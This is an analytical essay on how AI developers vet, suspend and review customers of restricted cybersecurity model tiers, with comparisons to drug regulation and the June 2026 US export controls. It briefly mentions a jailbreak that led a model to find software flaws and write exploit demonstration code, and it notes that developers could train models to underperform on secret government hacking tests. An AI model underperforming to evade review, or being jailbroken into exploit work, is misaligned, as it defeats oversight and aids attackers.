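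Anthropic's general terms also apply. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes in *Anthropic Usage Policy* that the policy lets Anthropic "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access without promising a warning, an appeal or time to fix the problem. The commercial terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, allow suspension if Anthropic reasonably believes a customer is breaking certain rules or there is a risk to Anthropic's services. They also allow it when the law forbids Anthropic to provide the service, so a customer can lose access without doing anything wrong, as happened under the export-control directive of June 2026.

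Some suspensions are automatic. For example, Anthropic suspends all of an organisation's workspaces when the organisation exceeds its user limit. This rule is easy to enforce but disproportionate, because adding a 26th person to a Specialized Access team during an emergency would cut off the other 25. Blocking only the extra user would enforce the same limit.

OpenAI returns individual members without the required hardware passkey to standard access, and they can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI tells them which requirement they no longer meet, but fixing the problem doesn't restore access. They have to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic is more lenient about some settings on its developer platform, where a workspace becomes active once it meets the security requirements.

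### What the companies leave unpublished

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can click "Request a review". Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline. It doesn't say what evidence would change a decision or whether vetted customers get a faster review. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic's instructions don't cover customers it has removed.

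A slow appeal can stop a whole company's work. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at one company, which complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a web form. After restoring the service, Anthropic explained only that the suspension had been a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, identifies the company as Belo, an Argentine startup, and puts the outage at about 15 hours. Belo was using ordinary accounts, but the same delay could do much more harm to a team responding to a break-in.

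Neither company's programme instructions include the number of vetted customers it has suspended or removed, the reasons, or the results of appeals. Anthropic has published totals for all its accounts, though they predate the 2026 programmes:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
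| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |

The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the later ones from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The low success rate could mean that most bans were correct, or that reviewers rarely change their minds. It is a poor guide to vetted tiers, where customers have already passed identity checks and do work that often looks suspicious.

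### Why drug regulators left their sanctions unused

The FDA can fine manufacturers that violate a REMS up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $10 million if the violations continue. It can also declare their drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship the drug between states.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013) reviewed manufacturers' assessments of 49 REMS drug-safety programmes. Nearly half of the assessments lacked information the FDA had requested, and ten were late. The FDA judged that only seven of the 49 programmes had met all their goals. Even so, it had never fined a manufacturer or withdrawn a drug's approval under the REMS rules, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*.

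One reason was that the FDA could ask manufacturers for particular evidence that a programme worked, but couldn't require them to provide it. A manufacturer could therefore follow the rules and still submit an assessment that was useless for judging the programme. The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek the power to enforce its requests.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) found similar problems in two opioid programmes, the fentanyl programme and a larger one for long-acting opioids. By September 2019 the FDA hadn't found a violation in either. The agency explained that a programme can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer. For example, the makers of long-acting opioids had to offer training to prescribers, but prescribers didn't have to take it, and fewer than half the target number did.

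The HHS Office of Inspector General also concluded that the available penalties weren't necessarily practical for simple violations and could reduce access for patients who needed the drugs. It recommended a quicker way to fine companies, for instance when a manufacturer makes no good-faith effort to supply data it could easily get. The FDA promised a working group to consider the idea. In mid-2025 the office still listed all four of the report's recommendations as open.

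Slow reviews weakened the FDA's oversight further. The agency took more than a year to respond to the third-year assessment of the long-acting opioids. The manufacturers submitted their next assessment five weeks after that response, using methods the FDA had just called inadequate. In the fentanyl programme, the manufacturers pooled their data, so the FDA couldn't tell whether one product was responsible for the prescribing for unapproved uses. A regulator can't penalise one company using evidence that doesn't identify it, and an AI developer has the same difficulty if an alert names an organisation but not the user.

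The DEA, the agency from the McKesson case, registers the companies, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs. When it seeks to revoke a registration, the registrant can normally keep handling those drugs until the proceeding ends. But if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, the DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the registrant's work with those drugs before any hearing.

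The Washington Post reported in 2016 that the DEA issued 65 immediate suspension orders in the 2011 fiscal year and nine in 2014. Former officials told the newspaper that DEA lawyers had begun to demand more evidence before approving a case.

Congress then raised the standard in the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016, which defined "imminent danger" for the first time. The DEA now has to show that a registrant's failure to meet its obligations has created a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur unless it suspends the registration. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued that this made the orders almost impossible to use against distributors. A distributor's pills pass through a pharmacy and usually a prescriber before they harm anyone, so an immediate threat is hard to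 prove.

The law can't have caused the earlier decline, because orders had already fallen by 86% two years before it passed. An agency can stop using a power just by asking its own staff for more proof.

An AI developer has fewer legal obstacles because its contracts let it act on a reasonable belief. But it may still hesitate to suspend an important customer. OpenAI has partners that build its models into products and services other organisations depend on, so suspending one could leave hospitals or utilities without protection, and would also cost OpenAI money. A developer has much less reason to hesitate with small customers, so it may suspend them too readily.

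Smaller sanctions with fixed triggers would help with both problems. If a testing firm doesn't answer an audit request within five working days, the developer could suspend the users concerned, and lower the firm's access tier after ten. Staff wouldn't have to choose between ignoring a large firm's delay and revoking its access, and small firms would get the same deadlines.

### Expiry and revalidation

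A developer can suspend a customer only after noticing a problem, whereas an expiry date ends access even if nobody has noticed one, unless the customer renews. Neither company's instructions for applicants give an expiry date for approval. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers, it moved existing members into them without a new application, and it didn't require Project Glasswing members to seek reapproval for current models under Specialized Access.

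The benefit of expiry depends on how well the renewal check works. Suppose a customer turns malicious at a random point in the year, monitoring never detects it, and each annual renewal check catches 80% of malicious customers. The customer would keep access for an average of six months before the first renewal. The chance of passing one or more renewals adds three months to that average, for a total of nine. Renewing every two years would double this to 18 months.

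If each review costs $300, renewing the 8,955 legitimate customers from the earlier example every year would cost about $2.7 million annually. Renewing them every two years would halve the annual cost. If renewal also wrongly turned away 10% of these customers, as the original check did, about 900 would lose access in the first year. The real number should be lower because they have already passed once, but a developer should still avoid repeating the whole application.

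| Method | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full review every year or two | Changes of owner, business or staff that nobody reported | Reviewers' time and wrongful refusals |
| Short annual confirmation | Outdated contacts, former staff and unneeded access | Little, but a dishonest customer can simply lie |
| Review after a reported change | New owners, new team leaders and new kinds of work | Depends on the customer to report the change |
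| Expiry at the end of a contract | Testing after the client's permission has ended | Frequent renewals and interruptions when a job overruns |
| Expiry after 60 days without use | Forgotten accounts that a thief could take over | Cuts off teams that need the model only in emergencies |

To stay in the fentanyl programme, prescribers and pharmacists had to repeat their training every two years, and patients had to renew a signed agreement. Even so, 23% of surveyed prescribers, all trained by the programme, wrongly thought patients could keep taking the drug after stopping their round-the-clock opioids. This mistake could kill a patient. An AI customer's renewal should therefore include a small audit of recent sessions, not just another course or form.

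US government agencies combine scheduled reviews with reviews after a change. *Personnel Security (PS)*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires periodic rescreening based on a person's level, time and position, and another check when someone moves to a riskier job. The U.S. Department of Education's *Contractor Security Vetting Requirements* (2024) gives contractors one business day to report that they have removed an employee from a contract for cause, and two for other removals.

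AI developers could adopt similar rules. An offensive tier might require customers to undergo a full review every year and to report within one business day when a user leaves the named team. Defense Access has many more customers and less dangerous permissions, so a short annual confirmation is probably enough, with a full review for customers whose work or ownership has changed. Emergency teams could keep unused access if they confirm their contacts and test their logins every few months.

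### A testing firm scans the wrong network

In a hypothetical case, an approved firm has 20 testers. At 2:10 on a Saturday morning, one tester's account starts scanning 400 machines that belong to a hospital group. None of the firm's registered contracts covers the hospital. The account may be stolen, or the firm may be helping a new client in an emergency. The developer can't yet tell which, so its first steps are the same in both cases.

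In the first hour, software stops the scan, suspends the tester's access to reduced safeguards and ends the open sessions. The other 19 testers keep their access. A reviewer saves the records that the developer is allowed to keep, and looks for the same targets or network addresses elsewhere in the firm's account. If they appear under other users, the reviewer suspends the whole firm.

The reviewer also phones the firm's security contact on the number the firm registered when it applied. Email is a bad choice because a thief may be reading it. If nobody answers, the reviewer tries a second contact and the hospital's security team. Asking the customer to turn off access would be too slow, because OpenAI warns that changes to a project's Daybreak settings can take about 15 minutes to apply. The developer should cancel the suspected credential itself.

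Suppose the security contact says that the tester is asleep and the firm has never worked for the hospital. The decisions are then:

- In the first hour, the developer tells the hospital which machines the account scanned and when.
- In the first day, it traces what else the thief did and cancels any other credentials the thief could have reached. If the firm can't say how far the intruder got, the developer suspends everyone there. It also gives the police the evidence it can lawfully share.
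- In the first week, the firm explains how the theft happened, replaces its credentials and confirms who its users are. The developer restores access a few people at a time. It lowers the firm's tier if the security controls were weak, and removes the firm if it had lied about having them.

Suppose instead that ransomware is spreading through the hospital, which hired the firm at 1:30 that morning. The tester was looking for infected machines before anyone had registered the contract.

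- In the first hour, the firm's security lead explains the emergency and gives the name of the hospital official who approved the work. The reviewer confirms this using a number from an independent source, then restores the tester's access for 24 hours, limited to the hospital's machines.
- In the first day, the firm supplies written authorisation. The developer extends access for the rest of the job and records that the alarm was false.
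- In the first week, the firm and the developer agree on a faster way to register emergencies. The suspension doesn't count against the firm in later reviews.

The emergency is harder to confirm if the ransomware has also taken down the hospital's phones. A thief could tell the same story, so the firm's word isn't enough to restore scanning. The developer could ask another contact, such as the hospital's insurer or the national cybersecurity agency, to confirm the emergency. Meanwhile, the developer could let the tester analyse the malware and write detection rules, which a defensive tier allows, and the tester could still scan the network with ordinary tools.

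If the firm stores its own records and the developer can't read them, the reviewer may not know which machines the account scanned. The firm would then have to check its logs, and the developer should keep the user suspended until the firm has done so.

### Suspending quickly without cutting off defenders

In the earlier monitoring example, alarms flagged 98 accounts, of which eight were malicious and 90 were legitimate. Suppose an hour of access for a malicious customer does harm m, and an hour of wrongful suspension does harm w. Suspending all 98 while someone investigates is worthwhile when:

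8m > 90w

This means that an hour of misuse has to be at least 11.25 times as harmful as an hour of wrongful suspension. If each customer has 20 users and suspending only the flagged user does one-twentieth as much harm, the condition becomes:

8m > 90 × w/20

Suspending one user is justified if an hour of misuse is at least about 0.56 times as harmful as wrongly suspending a whole firm. This makes it much easier to justify than suspending the whole firm, provided that the attacker controls only that user's account.

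The averages don't show how urgently some customers need access. Losing the model for an hour hardly matters to a team preparing next month's test, but it could matter a great deal to one trying to keep a hospital running. A developer should have someone on call day and night for its offensive tiers and let customers register emergency contacts in advance.

Suspensions should expire too. A policy could require a senior reviewer to renew an organisation's suspension after four hours and then every day, giving a written reason each time. Otherwise, a false alarm on a Friday night could keep an organisation locked out until Monday. Stolen credentials are the exception and should never start working again automatically.

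### What an appeal should contain

A suspension notice should give the customer enough detail to respond to the accusation. It should identify the user involved, the time, the rule that may have been broken and the general kind of activity that caused concern. It should also state what evidence would restore access, but it should not reveal the exact signal that flagged the activity.

The customer's appeal should then contain:

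1. The case number, the affected users and the work they were doing.
2. The authorisation for each disputed target, with its dates and a contact at the organisation that owns the system.
3. An explanation of any mismatch, backed by the same kind of evidence an audit requires.
4. If someone stole a login, the time the customer noticed, the credentials it has replaced and the accounts it has checked.
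5. The harm the suspension is causing, and the smallest amount of access that would prevent it.

The last item lets a reviewer restore one tester or one task before deciding the whole case. Someone who didn't order the suspension should hear the appeal. Four hours is a reasonable deadline for an active emergency, and five working days for other cases. A reviewer who rejects the appeal should tell the customer which piece of evidence failed and when they may try again. A seven-day wait is reasonable for a firm that lacked a document, but a customer that used the model to extort someone should have to wait longer.

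## Who should run the vetting

Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own criteria, review their own applicants and decide appeals from customers they have removed. A government could do this work instead, or developers could hand it to a shared body or one that none of them controls.

### Each developer alone

A developer knows its own model well and can tighten a rule the day it discovers a new kind of misuse. It can also decide quickly. Anthropic's target for Defense Access, for example, is two days.

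The developer knows much less about who is behind an application. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US government was concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. A company registry wouldn't reveal such a link, but an intelligence agency might know of it. That may be one reason Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

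Developers have a conflict of interest beyond the pressure to make sales, because giving one firm the best defensive tools gives it an advantage over its rivals. An essay by four Comcast employees, published by Aspen Digital, argues that individual developers shouldn't decide who gets early access. Comcast runs communications networks and could gain from a rule that favours infrastructure operators, but that doesn't undermine the essay's other point. Phone networks, power plants and banks all run different software, and no developer knows all of it, so a developer could unintentionally leave out a whole sector.

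### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took over deciding who could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials on 11 June that the models might be open to jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them.

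The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

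Checking organisations more carefully would not have solved this problem, because a bank's registration number doesn't show the nationality of the analyst using the model. To cut off only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed a nationality record for every named user, which is much more personal data than most customers have reason to provide.

Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Uren blames both sides. He thinks a phone call from Amazon's chief executive is a poor way to manage a national security risk, and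 that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns when it should have agreed to re-examine its safeguards.

The Commerce Department based the order on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of its advisory opinions had also held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

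The first customers regained access on 26 June, when a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Semafor put the number at more than 100 US institutions. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

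The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. At first, only the approved US organisations could use Mythos 5, while Anthropic coordinated with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

The government acted within about a day of Jassy's warning but took two weeks to restore access for the first defenders. It could not keep foreign spies from using the models without also cutting off allied hospitals and American banks.

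### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed an order that set up a gentler process. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text. The part on frontier models works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
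2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into that class.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those trusted partners together.

An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing and creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A company left off a partner list therefore can't use the order to demand a place or an explanation.

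The order covers early access to new models, not routine applications to Anthropic's or OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes. However, a government that helps choose the first users can influence who gets a head start.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August and reviewed it with companies on 4 August. The White House didn't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and companies that weren't invited had to guess what it contained. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described parts of it based on reports and a source. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the source said neither condition was clearly defined. It appeared to exclude open-weight models, and some of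 their makers feared that customers would switch to closed models approved by a government.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for the policy and received 132 pages, but these revealed it only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that officials had also told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviews.

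De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that nobody had published the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations with access to restricted models. The list in Lutnick's letter came from the export controls, and the executive order provides a separate route for choosing partners, but both lack published criteria. An electricity company that wasn't on the June list couldn't tell whether it had failed a security requirement, had never been considered, or needed more effective lobbying.

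### Publishing the rules and protecting the tests

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that critics of the secrecy come from both left and right. De Mooy makes the most specific demands. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the criteria for approving organisations. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The government would also give written reasons for its decisions, allow appeals to a different authority and publish yearly statistics.

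The government has good reasons to keep parts of this system confidential. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and then release it without review. A public list of approved organisations would help thieves choose targets. When the evidence against an applicant comes from an informant or an intercepted message, a full explanation of the decision could expose the source.

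These are reasons to protect the tests, the list and some of the evidence, but they don't justify hiding the criteria. Publishing a criterion such as "supplies water to more than 100,000 people and manages every device that will use the model" gives an attacker almost no help. De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical detail, and points out that encryption export rules have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while assessment methods stayed secret. An agency could also publish how many organisations it approved in each sector without naming them.

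Written reasons can work similarly. The applicant could receive the general ground for refusal, such as "ownership" or "account security", while a judge or inspector with a security clearance reads the rest. An applicant who sees only the general ground will find it hard to correct a mistake, so the cleared reviewer needs the power to overturn the decision.

De Mooy's rule that a model can be released once the deadline passes would be risky if applied to customers, because an understaffed agency could let in a front company by being slow. For a tier like Specialized Access, a missed deadline could instead return the decision to the developer, with a note that the government had not objected in time. The developer would then be responsible for the result and couldn't blame the government's delay.

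The European Union offers another example of the government's role. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. Those powers don't extend to approving customers, so they are a precedent for published rules more than for vetting.

### How drug makers used safety rules against rivals

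Restricted distribution of drugs shows what private gatekeepers can do when a competitor needs something from them. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to test it against the original, which usually takes a few thousand doses. For most drugs, it can buy these from a wholesaler. But a strict REMS, a safety program required by the FDA, can limit supply to certified pharmacies and enrolled patients, so the generic company has to ask the original drug's manufacturer, its future rival, for samples.

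Some drug makers cited safety when they refused to supply samples to rivals. Celgene sold thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, under a restrictive safety programme. The generic maker Mylan sued in 2014, alleging that Celgene was using the programme as a pretext to withhold samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. Mylan said the FDA had already accepted its plan for handling thalidomide safely. Celgene denied wrongdoing, and the two companies settled in 2019.

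The 2007 law that created the REMS system prohibited manufacturers from using its restrictions to block or delay generic competition, but it gave generic companies no direct way to enforce the ban. In 2018 the FDA tried publicity, publishing a list of more than 50 drugs whose makers had drawn complaints about access to samples. Some of those drugs had no REMS.

One of these was Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection. Its owner, Martin Shkreli's company, chose to restrict its distribution, though no safety programme required it, and raised the price to $750 a pill. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that Shkreli had illegally kept generic competitors out, partly through contracts that stopped distributors from selling to them.

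The CREATES Act of 2019 gave generic companies a remedy. For a drug with a strict REMS, it works like this:

1. The generic company asks the FDA for permission to obtain the drug and agrees to conditions for handling it safely. The FDA has 120 days to act on the request.
2. The original manufacturer then has 31 days to sell it enough for testing, on normal commercial terms.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't, the generic company can sue. A court can order the sale and award legal costs. Where the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason for the delay, it may also have to pay a sum as large as its revenue from the drug during that time.

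The Act also protects the manufacturer from liability if the generic company mishandles the samples. Because a regulator has also checked the safety plan, the manufacturer has lost its best argument for refusing to supply them.

### Whether AI developers could do the same

In one way, AI developers have less power over rivals than drug makers do. A competitor can build a frontier model without access to Mythos, while a generic company can't get approval without samples of the original drug. But many security companies don't build their own models, so they need one from a supplier that may also be a competitor.

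A small company whose product scans code for flaws needs Anthropic's approval to use a Mythos model in it, and Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Security. OpenAI likewise chooses partners for its cybersecurity programme while offering its own scanning plugin. Either developer could reject a rival product because it was unsafe or because it was a strong competitor, and the applicant might not be able to tell which from the rejection letter. The published evidence doesn't show that either developer has rejected a product to limit competition.

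Safety warnings can also affect competitors even when no one is refused access. In June, a report from Amazon helped to take Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. There is no sign that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, and it had money to lose because it resells Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company. A direct rival with the same access to officials might be less scrupulous. Before a government acts on such a warning against only one model, it should check whether others can do the same thing, as Anthropic later did in its tests.

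Under a version of the CREATES Act for AI, a competitor refused access could ask an outside body to check its product and security. If the body was satisfied, the developer would have a fixed time to grant access on its usual terms or explain to a court or arbitrator why not. The outside body would have to accept some responsibility for mistakes, because a developer that has to serve a company against its own judgement shouldn't be solely responsible for any resulting harm.

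Such a rule would need limits that the drug law doesn't need. Generic companies are given samples to help them copy the drug. An AI developer has a legitimate reason to stop customers from copying its model through distillation, and a copy without safeguards would also be a safety problem. The duty should therefore cover access for defensive products, and the developer should be allowed to limit volume and monitor for copying. It should have to apply the same limits to competitors as to its own scanning product's partners and firms that don't compete with it.

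### Shared and independent bodies

Competing drug makers sometimes run a joint safety programme. The makers of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, share a programme called iPLEDGE, so a pharmacy enrols only once, however many brands it stocks. A shared AI vetting body could save a testing firm from proving the same facts separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It would also see when an applicant gives different developers conflicting accounts of their work.

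Sharing a programme gives competitors another way to obstruct each other. The law used to require a generic drug company to join the original manufacturer's safety programme unless the FDA granted a waiver, so the manufacturer could delay a rival by dragging out negotiations over costs and control. The CREATES Act let generic companies run a separate but comparable programme instead. A new AI developer should also be able to meet a common standard without paying to join a programme that its rivals run.

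A shared programme also has a single point of failure. When iPLEDGE moved to a new computer system in December 2021, many doctors, pharmacists and patients couldn't get into their accounts, and patients missed treatment. If one body approved every user of advanced cybersecurity models, a similar fault could lock out defenders everywhere during an attack. During such a fault, developers would need to keep accepting approvals that were valid before it began.

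An independent body might avoid the conflicts of interest a club would have, depending on who pays. If it earned a fee only for each approval, it would have an incentive to approve more applicants. Charging the same fee whatever the decision would avoid this. Its reviewers would still lack the developer's record of what customers do with the model.

Several groups could host this work. Aspen Digital suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the industry councils for critical infrastructure could bring the parties together. It wants public answers on eligibility, duties, coordination, enforcement and the order in which organisations get access. RUSI lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, among the possible venues. RUSI concedes that standards bodies move slowly, and proposes starting with shared terms and published criteria and setting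 formal standards later.

Another reason RUSI wants a common standard is that, without one, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and a company already in political trouble can't easily refuse a demand. Companies could more easily resist a demand that broke a published standard. But the first attempts at cooperation haven't included everyone. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, noted that OpenAI wasn't named in the initial group and took this as a possible sign of distrust between the two companies, though Anthropic had invited others to join.

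### Sharing records of refused and removed customers

A customer whom Anthropic removes for extortion can apply to OpenAI the next day. A shared record of rejected customers could stop that. The closest existing arrangement is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, which lets them tell each other in confidence about attempts to misuse or break into their models. The Forum's *Progress Update* says this can include information about possible attackers, but it doesn't describe a list of rejected customers.

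The effects of such a list would depend heavily on whether it recorded refusals or removals. In the earlier worked example, the check refused 995 legitimate applicants and 40 malicious ones. Suppose they all apply to a second developer whose check is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. That developer would admit about 896 of the legitimate applicants and eight of the malicious ones. If it instead refused everyone on the first developer's list, it would keep out those eight malicious applicants but also the 896 legitimate ones.

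That trade is worthwhile only if an attacker does more than about 112 times as much harm as a defender does good. The assumed ratio in the earlier example was 1,000, so on those figures even this crude blacklist would be worthwhile. But it would shut honest people out of every developer's models, often because of one missing document. A second developer could admit many of them by treating an earlier refusal as a reason to ask for better evidence.

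Removal is much stronger evidence of malice than refusal. Suppose a developer investigates its alarms, hears appeals, and then removes the eight malicious customers it caught and two innocent ones. 80% of the customers on its removal list would be malicious, compared with about 4% of those on the refusal list.

Even a removal record can do a lot of damage if it is wrong. A penetration tester who lost access to every strong model might lose their job, and a leak could make them look like a criminal. The list should cover only deliberate misuse, false applications and resale of access, and developers should add an entry only after the customer has had a chance to appeal. Entries should expire after a few years. The person listed should know that the entry exists and which developer made it, and any correction should reach everyone who received the original.

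Persona, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use, could in principle tell one developer that an applicant matches a customer the other has removed, and give the general reason. The developers wouldn't need to exchange passports or conversations, but Persona would hold more sensitive information. Matching would also miss a removed customer who applies through an employee or a new company, and it could wrongly flag someone with a common name if it relied on anything weaker than a verified document.

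Competition law is another obstacle. Rival developers that agreed not to serve a particular security company could face a claim of an illegal boycott, especially if that company competed with them. It would be safer for each to share facts and make its own decision. US law already protects banks that notify the Treasury and then share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. AI developers would benefit from a similar law that narrowly defines what they may share. It should also require them to record the reason for every decision that relies on information from another company, so that an investigator could spot a pattern of shutting out rivals.

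### Dividing the work

| | Developer alone | Government | Shared or independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the threat | Knows its model and the misuse on its own service | Knows more about spies and front companies; needs technical help with models | Can compare applications across developers; doesn't see use unless they share it |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from customers and competes with some | May favour domestic firms or companies it likes | Depends on who pays for it and sits on its board |
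| Accountability | Mostly its contracts and reputation | Courts and legislators, but only if they can learn the reasons | Depends on its founding rules |
| Speed | Days for ordinary cases | About a day to stop access in June 2026, two weeks to begin restoring it | Slow to set up, then possibly days |
| Foreign applicants | Can admit them if the law allows | Likely to put them after its own citizens | Could use partners abroad, but can't override export law |

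No arrangement does well on every row, and different parts of vetting suit different bodies. Developers should keep making the ordinary decisions, because they can make them fast and they bear the consequences of misuse. They should use criteria that an outside body publishes and audits, and that body should hear appeals after the developer's final decision. For a defensive tier with thousands of members, sending every application to a government would add delay and put sensitive records in one more place, with little gain in safety.

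The government's knowledge matters most for the highest tiers, which foreign intelligence services would most like to access. The government could check the owners and staff of applicants for those tiers against what its agencies know, within a fixed number of days. It should still have the power to stop a release or remove a customer in an emergency, but under a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had the most reason to resent the June order, yet it also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that outsiders can see and question the agency's work.

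Foreign defenders are the hardest to fit into this scheme. A Dutch hospital can't vote in American elections and may have no practical way to challenge an American export order, yet attackers could use an American model against it. The Dutch government's cybersecurity agency could vouch for the hospital, so that Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't have to judge Dutch paperwork. The US government could agree in advance to accept recommendations from listed allies, while keeping the right to object to a particular applicant by a deadline. If the agreement also let approved organisations abroad keep their access while officials investigated a fault in the model, it would deal with the nationality problem of 12 June.

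## Measuring whether a tier works and when to end it

Whoever runs the vetting has to find out whether it stops enough misuse to justify turning away honest people. This is hard to measure. Regulators and researchers collected data for years on the American programmes restricting access to two drugs, isotretinoin and clozapine, but nobody has established how much the restrictions themselves improved safety.

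### What to count

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and refusals | By tier and type of applicant, such as testing firms, public bodies and individuals | People who expect to fail never apply |
| Waiting time | Share of all applications decided within 2, 7 and 30 days | An average of decided cases leaves out everyone still waiting |
| Wrongful refusals | A thorough second review of randomly chosen refusals | A second reviewer with the same documents may repeat the mistake |
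| Confirmed misuse | Cases per 1,000 approved accounts per year, with stolen logins and dishonest customers counted separately | The figure falls when monitoring gets worse |
| Time to detection | From the first harmful session to the alert, and from the alert to suspension | It leaves out cases that nobody found |
| Useful work | Serious flaws fixed, intrusions contained, defensive tools in use | Some of it needed only the public model |

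To estimate how many refusals are wrongful, a developer could pick 200 at random, phone the applicants and ask for the missing evidence. If 150 of the applicants prove legitimate, about 75% of refusals were wrongful, give or take six percentage points. Even a fairly good check normally produces a high share, as the earlier worked example showed. The share of all legitimate applicants that the check turns away is more informative, and it was only 10% in that example.

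Missed misuse is harder to measure because it leaves no record. A developer can estimate it by paying trusted testers to apply as sham firms, or to misuse approved accounts against machines the developer owns. If monitoring catches 24 of 30 planted cases, it detects about 80% of that kind of misuse, with a plausible range of 61% to 92%. This probably overstates how much real misuse it detects, because real attackers may be more careful than the testers.

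### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a tier has 1,000 accounts and a year passes with no known misuse. If each account independently has a chance p of misuse during the year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean year would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or three in 1,000 accounts. Dividing three by the number of accounts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

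In the earlier worked example, the admission rule allows a malicious share of only about 0.10%. To bring the upper limit on the malicious share down to that level, a developer would need a year with about 3,000 accounts and no detected misuse, assuming monitoring catches all misuse. If monitoring catches only half, the upper limit for 1,000 accounts doubles to 0.6%, and the developer needs about 6,000 accounts.

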